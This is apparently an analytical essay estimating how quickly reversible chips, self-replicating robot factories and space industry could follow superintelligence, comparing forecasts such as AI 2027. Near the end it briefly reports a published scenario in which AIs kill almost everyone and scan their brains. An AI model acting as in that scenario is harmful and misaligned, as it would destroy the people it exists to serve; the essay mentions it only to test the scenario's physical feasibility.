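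#### The price in speed

A chip can't save unlimited energy by running ever more slowly, because transistors leak current even when they are idle. Thornton gives the energy lost in each cycle as:

*loss = (RC/t) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × t*

A longer ramp reduces the first term and increases the last. For example, if a circuit leaks a hundred-thousandth of CV² in each period of RC, the best ramp lasts about 316 RC. Even without fixed losses, that ramp reduces energy loss by at most a factor of 79. Cutting the leakage a hundredfold raises this factor only tenfold, because the best ramp becomes ten times as long.

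More chips can make up for the lost speed. Where leakage is small, a chip at half speed loses half as much energy on each operation, so two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. This suits AI, which already divides its calculations among many processors, but not calculations whose steps have to run in order.

### How much ordinary chips can still gain

The table compares the energy used in chips with Landauer's limit at room temperature. The gate figures come from Thornton, and the last three rows use data from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, and the H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

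| | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching one gate, 28-nanometre chip | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 230,000 |
| Switching one gate, 45-nanometre chip | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 720,000 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| One 16-bit calculation on an H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 240 million |
| Reading one bit from a memory chip | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

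Ordinary chips can't close the whole gap. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that the transistors and wires in these chips could use. They assumed that each switch of a transistor must use between 10 and 350 times Landauer's limit, because a bit that could flip with less energy would be unreliable. They also assumed that one very simple calculation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, and that wires could work at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Their central estimate is that ordinary chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000.

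The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, so conventional chips would reach their limit in the mid-2040s. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research centre where Frank then worked, give a remaining efficiency gain of only about tenfold for conventional chips. Part of the difference may arise because the slides cover individual devices, while Ho and colleagues also count savings from simpler chips and shorter wires.

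Progress in energy efficiency may already be slowing. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest manufacturing process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. Five years at the usual pace would have brought a 3.6-fold gain, though part of that usually comes from better chip design rather than manufacturing.

### Chips that recover energy

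Engineers have built reversible chips since the 1990s, when a group at MIT that included Frank made several prototypes. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026), about a dozen research programmes have now made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a product.

The London company Vaire Computing, which Frank later joined, tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip did a calculation with about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip. Frank said it was the first chip to include both reversible logic and a power supply that recovers energy. The supply is a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth much as in a pendulum.

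Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the Ice River chip ran at 500 megahertz, a fraction of the speed of a modern processor. An ordinary circuit would have used 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River to charge a set of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much to add numbers. The second figure is a saving of 29%. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

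Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple so that its engineers could concentrate on the resonator. A second chip was supposed to have better logic and come closer to competing with ordinary chips. As of late September 2026, the news list on Vaire's website had no results from it. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. That looks optimistic for a small company with one published test, because the adder's saving would first have to be much larger.

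#### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so they avoid much of the loss in ordinary wires. A team at Yokohama National University built a simple processor from more than 20,000 superconducting switches, and in 2020 put the energy of each switching operation at about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That is half of Landauer's limit at room temperature. The processor still obeys Landauer's limit because it works at about 4 K, where the limit is some 70 times lower.

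Refrigeration cancels most of that gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 K, and real ones need several hundred or more. Cooling can't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase information, even in theory, because the refrigerator's work exactly offsets the savings. It can still help with the much larger losses in practical circuits. The Yokohama team estimated that its technology would use about 80 times less energy than conventional chips, even counting the energy used for cooling.

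*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that can flip using an estimated five times the theoretical minimum energy. Its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but the energy needed to cool it reduces that considerably, and a single bit is far easier to build than a computer.

### Why nobody sells one yet

Many of the obstacles come from the power supply, which has to send charge into the logic and take it back hundreds of millions of times a second. If it loses a tenth of the energy on every cycle, the chip can't cut its energy use more than tenfold, however efficient its logic is. DeBenedictis thinks the main problem has been losses in the inductor, the coil that stores energy between cycles. Distributing the slow voltage ramps across a chip is also difficult, because the usual amplifiers would waste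 energy and plain wires distort the signal.

DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of electrons and take up less space. He calculates that one layer could power a cooled chip that controls a quantum computer, while a top AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. He suggests borrowing methods from flash memory makers, who already stack many layers cheaply, but nobody has built a working reversible chip with these inductors.

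Another objection is that a computer that corrects random errors has to record what went wrong and eventually erase the record. This sets a minimum on energy use, but the minimum is low. If one operation in a million goes wrong, the records contain only about 0.00002 bits of information per operation. Checks that find nothing wrong leave a known result, which the machine can clear without erasing information.

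Designers also lack good tools. They still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, while ordinary chip designers use software refined over decades. Thornton's program, RENESIS, converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and is designed to minimise its energy use. On circuits he had set aside for testing, the program's optional improvements lowered the median estimated energy use by 9%. The estimates exclude the power supply, which could account for much of the energy use.

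#### Who would pay for it

Frank told Quanta Magazine that reviewers of his funding applications used to say industry should pay for the work, but when he went to industry, "they have no idea what you're talking about". Companies had little reason to listen while ordinary chips kept improving quickly. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* expresses doubt that Ice River's 30% saving will persuade the owners of large data centres either.

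The cost of chips helps explain this reluctance. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose a reversible chip cost the same and used the same energy at full speed. Running two of them at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity, but the second chip would cost $30,000. If chips cost only $300 each, running three at a third of the speed would cut the total cost from $3,300 to $1,900. Reversible computing is therefore much more attractive if automated factories make chips very cheaply, or if nobody can get enough electricity at any price.

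### How soon after superintelligence?

The basic theory is settled, so a superintelligence would not have to discover whether reversible computing is possible. It would have to design better circuits, power supplies and software, and perhaps invent new kinds of transistor. AI already does some of this work. Thornton used an AI agent to help develop and check RENESIS. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that a new processor design achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. However, the chip has not been manufactured yet, and Ice River performed worse in silicon than in simulation.

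Once a factory receives a finished design, making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and typically about three months. Testing might add another month. Ten rounds of test chips would then take more than three years, even if the AI needed no time to redesign each one. But a factory can print many small designs on one wafer, so each round could test hundreds of ideas.

Vaire took about four years to get from its founding to the Ice River test, and only a few months of that can have been manufacturing. If an AI did all the design instantly, the first test could come in about a twelfth of the time.

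Large-scale production would be slower if it needed new factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first advanced chip plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses a less advanced process, took less than three years. The first reversible chips may not need a new plant, since an existing factory made Ice River with standard 22-nanometre technology. New types of transistor or layers of superconductor would need new manufacturing processes, which take years to perfect. IBM expects its newest process to reach the market in about five years at the earliest.

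A superintelligence might therefore have a prototype with large energy savings within a year or two, after four or five rounds of test chips. Replacing most of the world's processors would probably take several more years, unless robots could build chip factories much faster than people do.

People might not need centuries to develop this technology, so AI may save less time here than in the other cases. Vaire aims for a 4,000-fold improvement in efficiency, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) describes as probably 10 or 15 years away. Companies that need investors tend to be optimistic, and it took 52 years to get from Bennett's paper to Ice River. But even if the improvement takes three times as long as Vaire expects, people would need less than half a century.

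### Why digital minds need cheap computing

Some writers expect most minds to run on computers one day. If so, the energy needed for each operation would help determine how many such minds could exist. The table uses the estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second for a simple model of a human brain and ignores the energy needed for memory.

| Type of chip | Power for one emulation | Emulations per gigawatt |
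|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 kilowatts | 1,400 |
| Best ordinary chip, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 3.4 kilowatts | 300,000 |
| Chip 4,000 times as efficient as an H100 | 175 watts | 5.7 million |

If digital minds could have good lives, more efficient computers would allow more of those lives with the same amount of energy. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that computers spread across our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10³⁸ human lives per century. At that scale, even a small gain in efficiency would allow an enormous number of additional lives.

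Landauer's limit also falls as the surroundings get colder. In 2017 Anders Sandberg and two colleagues suggested that advanced civilisations might be saving their energy until the universe cools, when each joule could erase far more bits. Bennett, Hanson and others disputed the physics in a reply. A civilisation with reversible computers would have less reason to wait in any case, since it would erase so few bits.

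Reversible circuits waste more energy the faster they switch, so they would be least efficient when running minds that think thousands of times faster than a person. With a fixed supply of power, the owner of reversible chips could run many more minds by slowing each one down.

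## Self-replicating factories and expansion into space

An invention has little effect until factories have made many copies of it. Suppose a superintelligence designs a robot that can do any manual job, and one plant makes 100,000 of these robots a year. That plant would take 10,000 years to make a billion. But if the robots also built a second plant within a year, and the number of plants kept doubling every year, total production would pass a billion in the fourteenth year.

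Factories that build factories would help with most of the technologies on Bostrom's lists. For example, they could supply the 2,400 scanners needed to scan a human brain, or new plants for making reversible chips. The result would be an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. The supply of workers limits production today, because companies can build more machines but still need people to run them.

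### From human hands to robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, and output rises about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number in about a year at first.
3. Nanotechnology takes over manufacturing, and the machines double in days or weeks.

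Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the rapid improvement of AI and to go more slowly. Once a company has trained a new AI model, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

Human workers could begin at once, because they can already do manual work. They might wear phones with cameras so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers moving to manual jobs. This gives 12, which they round to 10.

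The tenfold figure looks high. Twice as many workers using the same machines would probably produce less than twice as much, and the gain from better management may be smaller than Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 3. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, looked at US factories in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he expects AI to close only about a third of such gaps. He compares plants and Davidson and Hadshar compare firms, so the figures don't match exactly, but a factor of 3 is still hard to reconcile with his results.

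Growth can continue beyond this one-off gain only if robots do the physical work. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that robots mainly lack good control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines, so a machine with a skilled controller can do skilled work. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are still far from being able to build a chip plant.

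#### How they reach one year

A single robot probably wouldn't copy itself. A whole group of factories would do it together, with some making parts for the machines in others. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long this would take with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour. They start from the value of the equipment and buildings in US factories:

*doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value it produces in a year*

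In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to produce value equal to their capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) This ignores the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think factories that run day and night would make up for that. They then suppose that AI management could cut the time by a factor of 2 to 4, and conclude that the number of robots would double in a year or less. The factor of 2 to 4 is a guess, and without it the doubling time stays near two years.

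They also calculate how quickly a robot could pay for itself:

1. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000.
2. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months.
3. That price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which normally spreads its cost over about ten years. If robots double every year, each factory has to recover its whole cost in one year, so this part of the price rises tenfold. Building factories in a hurry also costs more. This lengthens the doubling time to one or two years.
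4. Free AI labour might halve the cost of making a robot, which brings the answer back to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the other. Their appendix also ends with an estimate of "a few years", which is slower than the one in their main text. One to three years seems a fair reading of the two estimates together. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

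#### What cheaper robots would do

If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Costs tend to fall as an industry produces more. In data that Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs in energy industries halved after output doubled between 2 and 10 times. They expect robot costs to halve after between 1 and 5 doublings.

The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

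| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double about once a month | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 16-fold |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 2,000-fold |
| 5 | 7.1 years | 260,000-fold |

A high starting rate therefore matters less than steadily falling costs. But the calculation assumes that everything robots need, including factories, mines and power stations, gets cheaper at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any input whose cost falls more slowly could hold back the rest.

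Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robot populations might eventually double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they have no brains and may be too simple for a good comparison. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that advanced machines might double in days or weeks, perhaps using nanotechnology.

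These animals show that complicated bodies can multiply quickly, but they grow from food that other organisms have already made, while a robot factory has to start with ore. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, gives examples of organisms that grow using energy from sunlight instead. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a couple of days, and cyanobacteria in as little as 12 hours, though neither has to make steel or computer chips.

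Davidson and Hadshar also extend their cost trends until the world has 100 trillion robots, their estimate of how many the Earth could power. The most conservative trend gives a doubling time of a few days, and the fastest gives less than a second. No factory could build a robot in that time, so the fastest trend must stop holding long before the world has that many robots.

### How fast US industry could copy itself

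Binder's series replaces the rough calculations about robots with government records of what US industries buy from one another. An economy that contains only machines and steel shows how his method works. In a year, one machine can make either two tonnes of steel or one new machine, which takes a tonne of steel. A stock of 300 machines grows fastest if 100 make steel and 200 make machines, because the new machines then use all 200 tonnes of steel. Any other split wastes steel or leaves machines idle. With the best split, the stock grows by 67% in a year, or by 57% if a tenth of the old machines wear out.

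The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this fastest growth rate for any number of industries. Binder did the calculation for 398 US industries in the first part of his series. He used input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They list how much steel, electricity and other inputs each industry needs per dollar of output. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

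A growth rate converts into a doubling time like this:

*doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate*

The table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time. In the "emergency" columns, factories run around the clock, as they might in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. In the "non-stop" columns, they don't stop even for maintenance. He expects robot factories to fall between the two.

| Assumption added | Emergency rate per year | Doubling time | Non-stop rate per year | Doubling time |
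|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Building takes time | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on these figures because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computers cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would double in about two years with factories running their present hours. Consumption affects the doubling time much more. The figures describe physical quantities, so a doubling means twice as much steel and machinery but not necessarily twice the GDP.

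The rates in the table describe an economy that already makes the right things. Machinery is now about 1% of US output, but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. To get there, investors would have to divert some of today's production into a separate robot economy, as Binder describes in the second part. If they invested a fixed amount *I* each year and the robot economy grew at a rate *g*, its capital after *t* years would be:

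*capital = (I ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)*

If *g* is 0.59 and investment is $300 billion a year (about 1% of US GDP), the robot economy would have roughly $9 trillion of capital after five years, more than all US manufacturers own now. Doubling the investment would double the capital at every date, but the growth rate would eventually settle at the same 0.59.

This simple formula assumes investors can immediately buy whatever they need, but in practice machine tools would be scarce and prices would rise. In a more detailed model, Binder found that electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Even with AI as good as people at every job, physical output would therefore take years to double for the first time.

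#### Old factories and smaller machines

Binder's first calculation keeps today's production methods, which companies chose because workers are expensive. In the third part he lets the methods change. Robots don't need offices, canteens or vehicles with driver's cabs. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life. They could even copy old factories. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery, and robot workers would be easy to make. The fastest rate at which US industry could copy itself has fallen by more than half since 1947, because so much technical progress went into replacing workers with equipment.

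With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. One reader of the third part suggested making everything five times smaller to speed it up, and the reader's own rough model gave a doubling time of about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, and the smaller machines would have to build full-sized ones before they were much use to people. Still, shrinking the machines is a way to gain some of the speed of nanotechnology without having to position individual atoms.

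### The energy limit

The fourth part of Binder's series asks what limits growth once technology improves. He starts with present technology, leaving out everything that exists only for human workers:

- With current energy sources, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, so output doubles in about 7 months.
- If industry runs on electricity from today's solar panels, the maximum is 0.48 a year, and output doubles in about 17 months.

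Construction delays would lower both rates. Solar power slows growth because a panel takes a long time to produce as much energy as was used to make it, a period called its energy payback time. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy powered by these panels can't grow by more than a tenth each day, even if it needs energy for nothing else. The payback time for today's large solar installations is about a year.

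Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to make them last for decades. With help from the AI model Claude, Binder designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. They use perovskites, crystals that absorb light well even in very thin layers. The electricity would travel 1,000 kilometres, and iron-based batteries would store some of it for the night. Binder calculates that, with current methods of making materials, the whole system would take 10.4 days to generate the energy needed to build it. The minimum set by the laws of chemistry is about three days.

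Factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has mostly new factories that have produced little so far. Binder's estimate for this system leads to:

*growth rate per day × (10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day) = 1*

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent processing materials and building factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder tried four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long power lines, and allowed up to twelve days of transport delay at each step. The shortest possible doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

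This limit applies only to energy, and the whole economy might grow far more slowly. The design also depends on unproven parts. For example, the catalyst in the batteries needs to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.

Binder excluded atomically precise manufacturing from his calculation of the limit. This technology would not remove the limit entirely, because very small machines would still need energy to make the materials for storing and transmitting power. If the machines used sunlight where it fell and did all their work there, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

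Shulman reached a similar figure from past trends. The best solar panels in sunny deserts take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Solar panels cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 by the time of his interview, so he thought another tenfold improvement was plausible. That would cut the time to less than a month, and he suggested that energy could double about once a month. Prices can fall because wages or profits fall, so his price trend is weaker evidence than Binder's count of materials.

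### What could hold it back

#### Chips and long supply chains

Robots need chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. In the comments on the first part of Binder's series, one reader suspected that the most advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chip-making equipment is only a small part of all the equipment in a fast-growing economy, so investors could make up for long delays by building more of it. The reader answered that money alone might not expand such a complex industry that much, and that chips might become the obstacle after the fourth doubling rather than at the start.

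The reader has a good point about the limits of the tables, because an input can account for very little spending and still be essential. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a dependence like this may not show up in the figures for an industry with hundreds of firms. Binder concedes in the fourth part that robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does, and that they are harder to analyse from basic physics. Another reader suggested relying on older kinds of chip, which are easier to make, as a partial solution.

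Shulman calculated that an AI chip doing the work of a skilled professional, valued at $100 an hour, could earn back its $30,000 price in 300 hours. Buyers could then pay much more for chips, enough for chipmakers to recover the cost of new factories quickly. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, took in about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. Very fast expansion could therefore be affordable, though a new factory would still take time to become reliable, however much was spent on it.

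Delays matter more as growth gets faster. For an economy with a single product, Binder relates the two like this:

*growth rate = r × e^(−growth rate × delay)*

If a self-replicating machine makes 12 copies of itself a year and each copy starts work immediately, the number of machines doubles every three weeks. If each copy starts work only after a year's delay, the number doubles every four and a half months. Making the machines ten times as productive would shorten that doubling time only to about two and a half months. A superintelligence would therefore gain more by shortening the delay than by making the machines more productive.

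#### Minerals, land and heat

Binder finds that metal scarcity would barely slow growth at first. Mining is only about 1% of US output, so even a large rise in its cost would have little effect. Oil is the exception, because an economy four times the size would use up most of what is left.

Binder's solar power system would eventually run short of several elements. At around 100 terawatts, compared with the 18 or so the world uses now, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though seawater holds plenty of iodine and other designs might not need caesium. Tin would run short before 1,000 terawatts. Binder's table implies that known copper resources would run out when panels covered a little over a quarter of the land on Earth, although he writes that copper would become a problem only after they covered most of it. Engineers could replace some of the copper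 with aluminium.

Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is only eight doublings from today's energy use. If energy use doubled every year, growth on Earth would reach this limit in less than a decade. If it doubled every month, growth would reach the limit in less than a year. The number of robots could double many more than eight times, because there are so few now, but the economy as a whole could not.

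Shulman put the limit slightly higher, at 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 10,000 to 20,000 terawatts. He regarded waste heat as the hardest limit to avoid. Nuclear plants producing 10,000 terawatts would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less, because the sunlight they absorb would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Even the lower figure of 10,000 terawatts would provide more than a million watts per person, enough to run 10,000 robots for each person if the robots were as efficient as human bodies.

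#### Permission and demand

Governments might refuse to allow any of this. Places such as New York and San Francisco already make it hard to build houses. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman replied that some governments would welcome factories that could make their citizens a hundred times richer, much as the United Arab Emirates attracted foreign business to Dubai. Stricter countries, he said, would then have to follow or fall behind economically and militarily. Binder makes the same argument and concludes that some government would agree.

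The argument is strong for ordinary factories, which a country could put almost anywhere, but weaker while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. The United States already restricts their export, so a government that wanted robots might be unable to get the chips they need.

Too little demand might also limit growth. A reader of Binder's first part asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support three or four doublings. After that, growth would depend on some owner wanting more for its own sake. Another reader suggested that demand could come from an arms race, which has no natural stopping point.

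#### Possible or likely?

In July 2026 Binder discussed his series on Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

This criticism is fair, because an input-output table can show how fast robots could multiply if they could do every job, but not whether they ever will. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He also argues that a few remaining human tasks would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could rise twentyfold before labour ran short.

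Another reason for doubt is that decades of better computers have not made economies grow faster. Shulman argues that this is because computers could do only a small share of the work. Past doublings of computing power each raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, but he expects each to raise it by a full doubling or more when AI can replace people in general. He also argues that a thousandfold rise in construction is plausible because it has happened before. About ten million early humans lived with little more than stone axes, and eight billion people now produce enormous quantities of things. That rise took many thousands of years, so it is better evidence that such a large change is possible than that it could happen quickly.

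### Taking Mercury apart

Once growth on Earth reached its limits, industry could keep growing in space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, which would allow another 31 doublings.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how to collect it in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). Machines would take the planet Mercury apart and turn half of it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough that lifting material off it takes little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg took it for granted that engineers could eventually reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence. They also assumed that:

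- the project starts with one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury
- a tenth of the sunlight they receive goes into lifting material off the planet
- half of that material is suitable for making collectors
- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit

Each new collector would provide energy to lift more of Mercury. On this timetable, the machines would remove the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

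The five-year delay largely determines how long the project takes. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square metre of collector receives about 9,100 watts. A tenth of that power can lift about three tonnes of material a year, enough to make some 400 square metres of new collector. If energy were the only limit, the swarm could therefore double in less than a day. If a superintelligence could reduce the delay to one year, the project would take about 8 years instead of 31 under the same assumptions.

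Heat may be a bigger obstacle. Taking Mercury apart requires about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. If machines did most of this within four years and 1% of the energy ended up as heat on the surface, the ground would reach about 2,100°C, hot enough to melt rock and steel. Keeping it below 700°C would make the job take well over a century, unless the machines wasted far less energy or had enormous radiators.

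The timetable also excludes the time needed to reach Mercury and build the first mine, factory and launcher that can make copies of themselves. The European and Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo left Earth in October 2018 and is due to enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026, though a more powerful rocket could make the trip much faster.

In "Eternity in six hours", Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Sun's output over about six hours would be enough to launch self-replicating probes towards every galaxy within reach. Such probes also appear on Bostrom's lists. They could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or about four billion at 99% of the speed of light. The universe's expansion would carry the rest away too fast for the probes to reach them. Even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed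 of light would take five million years to get there.

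## Published timetables compared

Few writers have dated the whole sequence from superintelligence to transformed technology, and those who have seldom start from the same event. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable, in a story about a fictional company. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a looser one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly AI progress itself might speed up. Hanson extrapolated from the growth rates of past eras. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

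The table adds three forecasts from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Starting event | What arrives | Time from start | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | superintelligence | robots in mass production, a million a month | 1 year | AI can convert existing factories very fast |
| Aschenbrenner | superintelligence | a century of research, stage unclear | under 10 years | billions of AI researchers can work in every field |
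| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | 1.5 years | better software keeps outpacing harder problems |
| Hanson | a new era of growth | an economy that doubles in weeks | a few years | the next speed-up resembles the last two |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI matches human research effort | a century of progress, averaged over all fields | 10 years | research effort keeps multiplying |
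| Amodei | AI smarter than Nobel laureates | 50 to 100 years of biology, including cures | 5 to 10 years | talent limits discovery more than experiments do |
| Yudkowsky | superintelligence | working molecular nanotechnology | days or weeks | designs work almost at the first attempt |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | new AI methods, without superintelligence | wide use across industries | decades | organisations change at a human pace |

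### The dates in AI 2027

In the story, AI reaches four milestones in 2027:

- March: it does the work of the best human programmer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- August: it can do every thinking task in AI research.
- November: it is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- December: it is a superintelligence.

For each step, the authors first estimated how long people alone would take to improve the software, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. In an alternative ending, the company slows down to make its AI safer, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

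#### A century in six months

By the middle of 2028, a century has passed for the company's AIs in six months. This means only that they think 200 times as fast as people, not that they have produced a century's worth of finished technology.

In November 2027, the company was running 400,000 copies of its best AI. At that number, the AIs would do 40 million years of thinking in the six months, which is also less than a century of the world's research. The world's ten million human researchers could do as much in four years, or in about 18 if each works 2,000 hours a year. The AIs in the story are far cleverer than people, so they should achieve more per year of thinking. But they have only six months to run experiments, a third of the usual length of a phase 1 drug trial.

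AI 2027 illustrates how much the need for experiments can limit progress. In its scenario for September 2027, a company with around 3,000 employees runs 300,000 copies of an AI at 50 times human speed. The copies are equivalent to 15 million people, or about 5,000 times the company's human staff. Yet its algorithms improve only 50 times as fast as before, because it lacks the computing power to test more ideas. Fields with slower experiments would presumably gain even less.

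#### Robots, cures and space

The first robots come from converted factories, where AI directs the human workers. The factories are in special zones where governments waive most regulations. By the end of 2028 these zones make a million robots a month. For comparison, factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in all of 2024.

*AI 2027* puts the doubling time of a self-sufficient robot economy at about a year, and somewhat less while the robot economy can still buy from the human one. One reason it gives is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, though making cars is easier than making another car factory. The estimate is at the fast end of the one to three years that Davidson and Hadshar's calculations suggest. The two estimates are not independent, because *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's work.

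Later events in the story require much faster growth. By early 2030 the robot economy covers large parts of the ocean. If production started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, factories would have made only about 20 million more robots by then, roughly one for every 70 motor vehicles in the world. To cover that much of the ocean, the doubling time would have to fall to weeks. The authors think this may eventually be possible, since some plants and insects multiply that fast.

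New medicines arrive weekly by mid-2028, and most diseases have cures by late 2029, two years after superintelligence. By comparison, the three phases of human trials usually take six and a half years in total.

In one published scenario, AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the results. Storing a scan is a much earlier stage than running a working emulation, but even with microscopes a hundred times as fast as today's, each brain would take 2,400 microscope-years to scan. Scanning eight billion brains in a year would need about 19 trillion microscopes, so the robots would have to use a completely different method.

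By 2035, machines have turned trillions of tonnes of planetary material into satellites around the Sun. Ten trillion tonnes is about one thirty-millionth of Mercury's mass, so this is just the beginning of the project Armstrong and Sandberg described.

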